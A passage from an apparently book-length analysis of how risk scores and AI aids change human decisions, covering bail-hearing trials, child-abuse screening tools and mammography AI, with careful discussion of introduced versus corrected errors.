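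The authors describe their estimates as relatively precise, but these intervals are wide for judging whether the score adds errors. For new crimes, the interval runs from 90 errors prevented per 1,000 cases to 55 added. Suppose the score changed only the 5.6% of decisions needed to explain the rise in agreement, and every change was an improvement. A simple comparison with this many cases would probably still have missed the benefit, because it needs a difference of about seven percentage points to reach significance. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit or harm, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

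Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of case where showing judges the score would help. For new crimes, they estimated that judges should see it only when the person scored fairly high on both six-level scales and had the flag for violence. Showing the score only in those cases would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### The score alone and a language model alone

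The trial had no group of hearings decided by the score alone, and no court would have allowed one. The researchers knew the score's recommendation in every case, so they could still estimate how the score would have done alone, but the data give only a range for this estimate.

The 943 cases in the first table can also be used to compare the judge's decisions made without the score with decisions based on the score alone. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together. In 195 cases the judge gave a signature bond but the score alone would have led to cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. If, for example, 145 of them attended court and 50 did not, using the score alone would have produced 95 more errors than the judge made in these cases. In the other 89 disagreements the judge required cash but the score alone would have led to release, and nobody can observe what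 a release would have led to. If all 89 people would have attended, the judge was wrong every time, and using the score alone would have produced only 6 more errors overall. If none would have attended, it would have produced 184 more.

The method used to compare the two groups of hearings fails here because it requires counting the successful releases under each system, and nobody carried out the score's release decisions. The gap between the best and worst case is twice the number of unobservable disagreements, so it is narrow when the person and the tool mostly agree. D'Amour explains that a second group of hearings narrows it further, because judges who saw the score released some people of a kind that judges without it had not released. How those people behaved after release supplies some of the missing outcomes.

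Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have led to substantially more needless bails than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white arrestees, without significantly reducing wrong releases. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on ℓ. On new crimes, the judge was clearly better if a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The score alone was not clearly better at any value of ℓ the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

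So if the two kinds of error count equally, the judge's advantage is statistically clear only for violent crime. This is partly because only about 5% of people committed a new violent crime, while the score recommended cash bail for about 36%. Most of its cash bail recommendations would therefore count as needless on that measure, regardless of how they did on the other two.

The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model released in 2024. They gave it the facts that go into the score, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked for a decision. It too was harsher than the judge. It would have required cash bail needlessly in many more cases, and its rate of wrong releases was generally not significantly different. This is a weak test of what language models can do in court, because the model is old and had neither the police account nor anything the lawyers said.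 The prompt also told it to demand cash when the risks were "too high" but didn't define that. A current model with the full file might do much better or might be just as harsh. Researchers could use the trial's data to find out without letting a model decide real cases.

### Why a trial cannot count introduced errors

As with the clinic's 1,000 moles, the formula gives the score's net effect but not the number of errors the score introduced. But the error rates set limits on that number.

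Let e₀ be the error rate without a tool, e₁ the error rate with it, and i the share of cases that are right without it and wrong with it. Every introduced error is an error made with the tool, so i is at most e₁. It is also a case that the person would have got right alone, so i is at most 1 − e₀. In the other direction, errors made with the tool are either introduced or inherited, and at most e₀ can be inherited. At least e₁ − e₀ must therefore be introduced, if that number is positive. Together,

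max(0, e₁ − e₀) ≤ i ≤ min(e₁, 1 − e₀).

In the clinic, where errors fell from 10% to 8%, the tool could have introduced errors in anywhere from 0% to 8% of cases. A larger trial would give more precise estimates of e₀ and e₁ but would not shrink this range. If errors rise from 8% to 10%, the tool must have introduced errors in at least 2% of cases. Error rates alone therefore can't prove that a tool introduces errors unless the overall error rate rises.

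Splitting the cases by type can reveal introduced errors that are hidden in the overall rates. Suppose half of the cases are easy, and errors on them rise from 2% to 6% with the tool, while errors on the hard half fall from 18% to 10%. The overall error rate still falls from 10% to 8%, but the tool must have introduced errors in at least 4% of the easy cases, or 2% of all cases.

In the Dane County table, agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 points, so the score must have changed at least about 5.6% of decisions. The judge has only two options, so each change went either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the score had no net effect on errors, half of those changes introduced errors and half corrected them, or at least about 28 of each per 1,000 cases. The estimates are too uncertain to rely on that number, but they fit a score that corrected some errors and introduced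 others at least as well as one that only passed on errors judges were already making.

### Whether introduced errors should count separately

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proposed a general definition of harm from automated decisions as how much worse off someone is than they would have been under a default action. Straitouri and colleagues adapted this definition to decision support by using the decision-maker's unaided judgement as the point of comparison. In their method, the designer chooses a maximum acceptable rate of harm, and an algorithm finds tool settings that are expected to keep harm below it. Two tools with the same final error rate can therefore be rated differently, because one introduces more errors that the decision-maker would have avoided alone.

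There are two reasons to want this. Someone jailed because of a misleading score has a complaint against the county that bought it, even if another misleading score set someone else free. The people harmed may also differ systematically from those who benefit. If a score spared mostly white arrestees from needless bail and imposed it mostly on non-white ones, a net effect of zero would hide an injustice.

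Someone who cares only about the net effect can reply that the errors a tool would have corrected are just as bad for people as the errors it introduces. Rejecting a tool that corrects 50 errors and introduces 30 protects 30 people but leaves 50 others with wrong decisions. Nobody knows before the hearing who will be in which group, and an arrested person offered either a 10% or an 8% chance of a wrong decision would presumably choose the 8%.

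The separate count also depends on which system came first. If the county had always used the tool and was considering dropping it, doing so would bring back the 50 errors the tool corrects, and "do no harm" would be a reason to keep it. This seems a serious objection to treating introduced errors as worse in themselves. It does less to weaken the practical case for estimating them, since a county that knows where its score misleads judges can withhold it in those cases.

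### What the trial leaves uncertain

The published data are interim. Shin, Jiang and Imai say in the documentation for their software package, *aihuman*, that the data cover half of the trial's observations and half of the follow-up period, and that they use them "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". The journal article puts the share at around 40% of enrolled cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues have since reported to the county on the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), so the interim figures are not the final evidence on the score.

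Ben-Michael and colleagues don't state how many judges took part, and often refer to "the judge" in the singular. The statistical intervals account for chance differences between cases but not between judges. If only a handful of people made all 1,891 decisions, the results describe how those people used the score, and judges elsewhere who defer to it more could produce a different net effect from the same recommendations.

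Judges may also have carried lessons from one hearing to the next. After seeing a few hundred scores, a judge probably knows that pending charges and missed court dates add a lot of points, and may give them more weight even when she has no score in front of her. The hearings without the score would then show how judges decide after learning from it, not how they decided before the county had it. Any benefit or harm from this learning would appear in both groups and cancel out. The researchers tried to limit such spillover by using only first-arrest cases, and they cite earlier evidence that hearings did not affect each other. But this restriction does little to stop a judge from learning from other people's scores.

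*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to study this kind of problem. The researchers redistributed the cases among simulated judges with various biases and measured how much the estimated effect changed. Such simulations can show that a trial's result is sensitive to judges' habits, but they can't show which habits the real judges had.

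The definition of an error is debatable too. Ben-Michael and colleagues call cash bail correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, and they acknowledge that this ignores what happens under cash bail. Some people would miss court or reoffend either way, for instance after paying the bail, so cash bail prevents nothing in their cases. The definition also judges decisions in hindsight. If ten people each have a 20% chance of missing court, releasing all ten may be sensible, but it will produce about two errors by this definition. Some of the trial's baseline error is therefore bad luck that neither a judge nor a score could have avoided.

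Sister trials may reduce some of these doubts. *Triage Score* (2026) uses one such trial, from four Utah counties, where judges made their first decision from a paper file without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the materials the judges saw, so they can study what the score added. A score might matter more there than in Dane County because no lawyer is present to supply information the score leaves out.

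### Scores in everyday use in Kentucky and Virginia

After the trial, Dane County began providing the score for all eligible defendants in custody, as *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced. The county therefore no longer had a group of hearings without the score. Researchers who study scores already in general use have to base their comparisons on something else, such as the date of a roll-out, a cut-off between risk levels or, for one child-abuse score, a software fault. These comparisons are less reliable than a randomised one because other things may change at the same time, but they can cover many more judges over many more years.

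Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Supporters of risk scores expected courts to release many more people without endangering the public. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly. The change then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also rose. A trial that stopped after the first year would have overstated the lasting effect.

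*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied the same Kentucky reform, under which judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason for requiring it. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same risk level. Testing only the score for racial bias would have missed this disparity, because it arose in the judges' decisions, which were meant to be the safeguard.

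Virginia introduced a score to help judges identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies who could safely avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2022) found that sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that youth raised the score considerably, because young people reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Measured by reoffending alone, a lenient sentence for a high-scoring 19-year-old looks like under-reliance on the tool, but the judge may have understood the risk and decided that other things mattered too.

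## Risk scores for child-abuse reports

People who screen reports of child abuse decide without meeting the family, using a caller's account and some old records. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners have also had a computed risk score since August 2016. A software fault then displayed wrong scores for some families, which gave researchers a rare chance to study how screeners respond to errors in a tool they use every day.

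### How screeners decide

The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires the county to investigate some of them, mostly allegations of physical or sexual abuse. Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which mainly allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that these discretionary cases made up about 85% of the reports it examined. If the screener decides to investigate, a caseworker visits the home and may open a case for services or, in severe situations, ask a court to remove a child.

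Many of these decisions are hard. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) describes a case in which a relative reported that a one-year-old's parents were using cocaine and had left the child alone in a filthy house. Records showed past drug problems. But a worker sent to check had found a clean house and a mother who had been sober for a year. The father had a job but said he was using again.

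Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's history in the county's databases, including arrests and earlier foster placements. The county couldn't tell whether they had looked. Screeners had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and they never learned how their decisions turned out.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20, without using what the caller said. The first version estimated each child's chances of entering foster care and of being reported again, and displayed the highest score for any child on either measure. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

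Nobody has a full count of the mistakes screeners made without the tool, because of the same selective labels that hid needless bails in Dane County. Rittenhouse and her co-authors use foster care as a rough guide. Before the tool, in 1.5% of discretionary reports about white children and 3.0% of those about Black children, screeners closed the report and a child entered foster care within six months. As for needless investigations, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that 63% of investigations ended without the county opening a case. Neither measure is a true error rate. Some of the investigations, for example, were presumably reasonable given what the screener knew.

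### The software fault

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero instead of a real count or a "yes", including for parts of a family's child-welfare history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but a few were more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports with both the scores the screeners saw and the scores they should have seen.

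This is a *natural experiment*, in which an event that researchers did not arrange puts similar cases in different conditions. No ethics board would let researchers show false scores for real children, so an accident was probably the only way to get this evidence.

Screeners did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of discretionary reports both before and after they began using it, but chose different ones. Among reports that should have received the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

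They also seem to have noticed many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Caseworkers, who did not see the score, then accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Reports that warranted the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the screen showed.

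If the score on the screen made no difference to these reports, something else must have caused the rise from 58% to 71%, perhaps screeners reading the records more carefully once the county had introduced the tool. Alternatively, the score may have had an effect that went undetected because too few scores were badly wrong.

Scores that were too high test for commission errors. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they resisted the false labels somewhat more often. They would have investigated many of these families anyway, so 57% overstates the rate of introduced errors. Screeners investigated about 45% of reports on average, and before the tool they had investigated 58% of those that would have deserved the label. If they would have investigated between 45% and 58% of the wrongly labelled reports without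 the label, it caused at most about 12 extra investigations per 100. Students in the flight simulator followed a similar share of wrong instructions, 65%, but would have made almost none of those mistakes unaided.

Screeners had several advantages over the software. They had heard or read the allegation, and they could open the original records, which still had the correct history where the software had counted zero. They had also learned the job before the score existed. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a procedure in which screeners review the allegation and the family's history before they run the tool, which may help them notice a score that doesn't fit the case. De-Arteaga and her co-authors couldn't vary these conditions, so they don't know which ones mattered, or whether screeners who have always had the score would do as well.

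The fault is good evidence about commission errors because the decisions were real and the screeners did not know they were part of a test. It is much weaker evidence about children's safety. A "correct" score is only the one the model should have displayed, and the model may have been wrong about the child. The fault also wasn't random, since only families with something on record could receive a false zero. Caseworkers' decisions to offer services provide no information about harm to children whose reports the screeners had closed.

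### Screeners and racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined what would have happened if the county had followed the score without screeners. The county sent them corrected data after publication, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of children in discretionary reports whom the county investigated, or would have investigated if it had followed the score alone.

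| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Screeners' departures from the score kept the gap 10.8 points smaller than it would have been under the score alone. Part of that difference may arise because the score alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children instead of 47%. The tool's net effect is the difference between the first two rows, which barely differ.

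In the original analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which is more accurate.

Rittenhouse and her co-authors found a larger benefit in data from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool was associated with a 3.3-point reduction in this gap. Among reports with the highest scores, the reduction was 6 points, or 65% of that group's earlier gap. The tool makes an investigation the default for most of these reports, so the gap among them seems to have narrowed because screeners accepted the advice more consistently. Screeners and the score can therefore each reduce the other's racial disparities.

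Foster placements soon after a closed report also fell, from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 reports for white children and from 30.2 to 27.0 for Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. If the tool caused these changes, it reduced both missed cases and unnecessary investigations.

However, they come from a simple comparison of the years before and after. The overall racial gap in investigations also partly returned over time, though not among the highest scores. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were also on the team that built the tool. The paper's conclusion may well be right, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

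### A randomised trial in Colorado

One county in Colorado ran such a trial with a similar tool from November 2020 to March 2022. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the results for 4,681 children. The county's teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they investigate about 30% of them. Random assignment determined whether a team could see a family's score, and the family stayed in the same group if it was reported again. The score used past records to predict whether a child would be removed to foster care. It came with no default decision, and teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

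The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whose reports the teams closed as well as those they investigated. This is a considerable advantage over foster-care data. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068), and the 95% interval runs from roughly 43% fewer visits to 2% more.

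Grimon and Mills combined injuries with five other types of hospital visit, such as those for drug exposure or self-harm, into an index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six components moved in the same direction. They had registered the components in advance but not the index, so this result calls for some caution. The share of children with extremely high values fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but they had not planned that test either.

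Teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated no more families overall and no more families with high scores. A study that measured the tool's effect by how often people agreed with it would have found almost none.

Among families with the same score, teams chose different ones to investigate when they could see the score. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whose reports the team closed also had fewer relevant hospital visits afterwards, which suggests that teams got better at recognising who was safe.

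Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Notes from the meetings partly support this. With the score, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the researchers can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well as the score.

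The county also has a good reason not to investigate every high-scoring family, because the score predicts how likely a child is to be removed, not how much a visit would help. Within the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. Another visit might help them less than a first visit would help a child whose situation has just become worse.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had used the score alone, investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, the result was no better than what teams achieved with it. In this trial, teams using the score therefore seem to have done at least as well as either the teams or the score alone.

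The evidence on race is thinner because only 170 of the children were Black. Teams with the score investigated far fewer low-scoring Black children, but the estimated reductions in health disparities are not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for those disparities, but the February 2026 version attributes that result to a problem with a statistical command.

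### Objections and later versions

Families have no say in how the agency uses these scores. Screeners decide without hearing from parents even when no score is available, so that lack of input is also part of the baseline. But the score adds something that parents can't easily challenge, since even the screeners receive no explanation of it, and a single database fault can misrepresent many families in the same way. Still, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain uses.

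A more serious objection is to the data used to build the score. Critics in an Associated Press investigation, published on the Pulitzer Center's website, say the data mostly describe poor people. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) discusses how excessive surveillance of some families can become part of the score. For example, a neighbour's unfounded report leaves a record that raises the family's score, which makes an investigation more likely next time. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model predicts removal from home, which is partly the agency's own decision.

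The Colorado data support both sides of this dispute. The score predicted later hospital visits, so it measures more than the agency's habits. But if used alone, it would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to their children. Teams avoided this during the trial, but seventeen months is too short to show whether extra records would gradually raise some families' scores.

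Results from one version or county may not hold for another. Allegheny replaced its first version in late 2018 and has revised the tool since, so the evidence from the fault concerns software the county no longer uses. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), an independent evaluation of the first version, found an early gain in accuracy that partly disappeared over time, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). The Colorado teams discussed each report as a group and had no default to override, and either difference could explain why their trial went well.

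In a newer natural experiment, *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above the score at which an investigation becomes the default with children just below it, who should otherwise be very similar. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the following two months. Investigations also made a parent more likely to go to jail, an effect on the family that injury counts don't measure.

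## Computer aids for reading mammograms

Mammography is a good place to count the errors of a tool that a human supervises, because most of the dangerous tumours that radiologists miss eventually grow large enough for someone to notice. A social worker who closes a report, by contrast, may never learn whether the child was safe. Researchers have counted these errors for two generations of mammography software. American regulators approved the first in 1998, and the second is now spreading through European screening programmes.

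### How many cancers radiologists miss

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads the images and decides whether to *recall* her for further tests. Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists judge the images separately. In Germany, if either suspects cancer, both discuss the case with a head radiologist before deciding on a recall (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

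Two radiologists reading the same mammogram still miss more than a quarter of cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary double reading found 73.8% of cancers in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. The rest were *interval cancers*, found between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. An earlier report on the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), gives the other counts. For every 10,000 women, double reading found about 50 cancers, missed about 18 and led to the recall of about 145 women who did not have cancer. Not all of the 18 were mistakes, since a fast-growing tumour may have been invisible at the screening. The German programme found a similar share of cancers, 70% to 72%, according to *AI software as a third reader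 in breast cancer screening*.

The share of cancers that a single reader misses is harder to measure because it depends on how long researchers keep counting. Radiologists at seven American facilities found 80.4% of the cancers diagnosed within a year, but they recalled one woman in ten, about five times the Swedish rate. In the British data in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the first of two readers found 43.7% of the cancers counted over 39 months. Comparing these percentages across studies is therefore misleading, and a fair comparison needs the same follow-up period with and without the software.

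### Marks on a film

First-generation programs, known as *computer-aided detection*, scanned a digitised mammogram for suspicious areas, such as specks of calcium, and marked them for the radiologist to look at again. The radiologist then decided whether any mark justified recalling the patient.

Researchers in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded group of American mammogram registries, tested what this did in ordinary clinics. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced the software during that time, with these results:

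| | Before the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With the software, radiologists recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and biopsies rose by 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose, but this could easily be chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. The software led to an estimated 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. The facilities were not randomly chosen, but their patients and radiologists stayed much the same, and adjusting for the remaining differences did not change the conclusion.

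The false alarms later became rarer. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, summarises a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006. At centres that adopted the software, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

By then clinics were replacing film with digital images, which might have suited the software better. Consortium researchers compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it. The 271 radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and their specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The researchers did not compare biopsy rates. American insurers and patients were paying more than $400 million a year for the software at the time.

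One result suggests that the software may have done harm. Among 107 radiologists who used it for only some mammograms, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The missed cancers would be omission errors, like those in the flight simulator. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to report certain visible tumours if the software had not marked them. But the Consortium researchers advise caution about the difference in sensitivity, because it comes from a subgroup and clinics may have used the software for harder cases.

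### Why early tests were misleading

Early evidence for the software came largely from *reader studies*, in which radiologists read a selected set of mammograms with a much higher share of cancers than a clinic would see. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows how this selection can make a tool look better than it is. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women whose cancers earlier readers had missed. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%.

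Across all the readings, that came to 58 more cancers identified and 118 more false alarms, or two false alarms per cancer. Most people would probably accept that trade. But in a clinic only about 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer to find, so the same percentages give

extra cancers found: 5 × 0.099 ≈ 0.5

extra false alarms: 995 × 0.070 ≈ 70

or about 140 false alarms for each additional cancer. This is close to the 157 recalls that the Consortium researchers estimated from real clinics. The software hadn't become any less accurate. It was just that nearly everyone it was now used on was healthy.

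The number of marks made things worse. In the reader study, the software marked something in 82% of the women without cancer. The Consortium researchers calculated that, even on optimistic assumptions, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one cancer that she would otherwise have missed. She will recall more healthy women if she takes the marks seriously, but learning to ignore them means ignoring the useful one too. Radiologists learning to ignore the marks may explain why false alarms declined over the years without any gain in cancers found.

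### The Swedish trial

MASAI tested a newer AI system, Transpara, on 105,934 women in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. A computer randomly assigned each examination either to ordinary double reading or to a new procedure:

1. The AI gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologist can see.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score below 10. Two radiologists read those that score 10, about 7% of the total.
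3. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marks suspicious areas. The radiologist reads the images first and then turns on the marks.
4. Radiologists have instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk, unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

The table combines the results from Hernström's and Gommers's papers.

| | AI procedure | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
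| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer |

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI procedure (95% interval 76.4–84.2) and 73.8% without it (68.9–78.3). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. With the AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms, while doing a little over half as much reading. They also often overruled the AI, recalling only 39% of the examinations it placed in the highest risk category, despite the instruction to recall unless the finding was obviously false.

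The trial mainly tested whether removing most second readings would let more cancers through. The researchers used a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether a new procedure could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20%, so the AI procedure would pass only if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the rate under the ordinary procedure. The top of the 95% interval for this ratio was 1.18, so the AI procedure narrowly passed.

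Passing doesn't show that the AI procedure reduced interval cancers. The data are consistent with anything from about six fewer per 10,000 women to about three more. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, ran the headline *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, but the trial established only the reduction in workload. Choosing the margin is also partly a value judgement about how many additional missed cancers would be tolerable in exchange for so much less work. A health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably want a stricter margin.

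### A comparison of two workflows

Besides advising radiologists, the AI in this trial determined which examinations got a second reader, so the two groups differed in the number of readers as well as in what the readers saw. The 29% increase in cancers found is the effect of the whole procedure and doesn't show how the scores and marks changed a radiologist's judgement.

For example, a radiologist might see a score of 2, look at the images less carefully and miss a cancer, while the marks on other women's images help her find three. The trial's results would show a net gain of two cancers detected. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to influence radiologists, and call this a "beneficial bias". They hoped a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall a woman and a high score would make them less likely to overlook something. This probably helps on average if the scores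 are good, but it puts a woman whose cancer gets a low score at a disadvantage, and usually only one radiologist reads her images.

The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. By the same reasoning as in the bail trial, anywhere from none to all of the 82 could be cancers that double reading would have caught. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice can measure such errors more directly, though under artificial conditions. MASAI could also have included a third group, with readers allocated as in the AI group but with the scores and marks hidden. Comparing these two groups would have isolated the effect of the advice.

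MASAI compared the whole new procedure with the one it would replace, so a health service doesn't need that breakdown to decide whether to adopt it.

The effect may also have changed during the trial. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the AI procedure and 5.1 without it. Subtracting these women's results from the final totals leaves roughly 7 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without it among the remaining women. Hernström and her co-authors suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and trusting it more, though chance could also explain the change. If trust did grow, it would have increased both the benefit of the AI's good advice and the danger of its bad advice.

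### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM, the German study that Eisemann and colleagues report, is much larger than MASAI but not randomised. In it, 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the AI group, at least one of them used a viewer with an AI system called Vara, which tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. The system also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared if a radiologist judged an examination to be normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

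After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the other, a change of −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%).

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination and could already see the "normal" tags in their list. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom tools. This left the comparison group with a larger share of suspicious examinations. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists involved.

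Without the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the other group 6.0. Recalls were clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 versus 38.4, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment being right. The researchers checked it by substituting a placebo for the AI in their calculations, and found an effect on cancer detection of only 0.8%. But the interval for that check runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, which does not rule out a bias more than half as large as the reported benefit. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Vara.

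The safety net provides more direct evidence about advice, because its alert appeared after the radiologist had already given an assessment. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some of them. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas first-generation software produced thousands of false marks for each additional cancer.

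The "normal" tags may have introduced some errors. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with this tag in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the group read without the AI viewer. At the second group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36, so the tags might have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. This estimate is rough because it uses unadjusted counts, and the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women, which doesn't fit the idea that they were paying less attention. Even if all 16 missed cancers were real, the safety net probably corrected many more errors than the tags introduced. Following up the tagged women for interval cancers would give a better answer.

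### Cancers that did not need finding

Finding more cancers can harm some women through *overdiagnosis*, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery or radiotherapy she does not need. The usual statistics count her case as a success, even though for her it is an introduced error.

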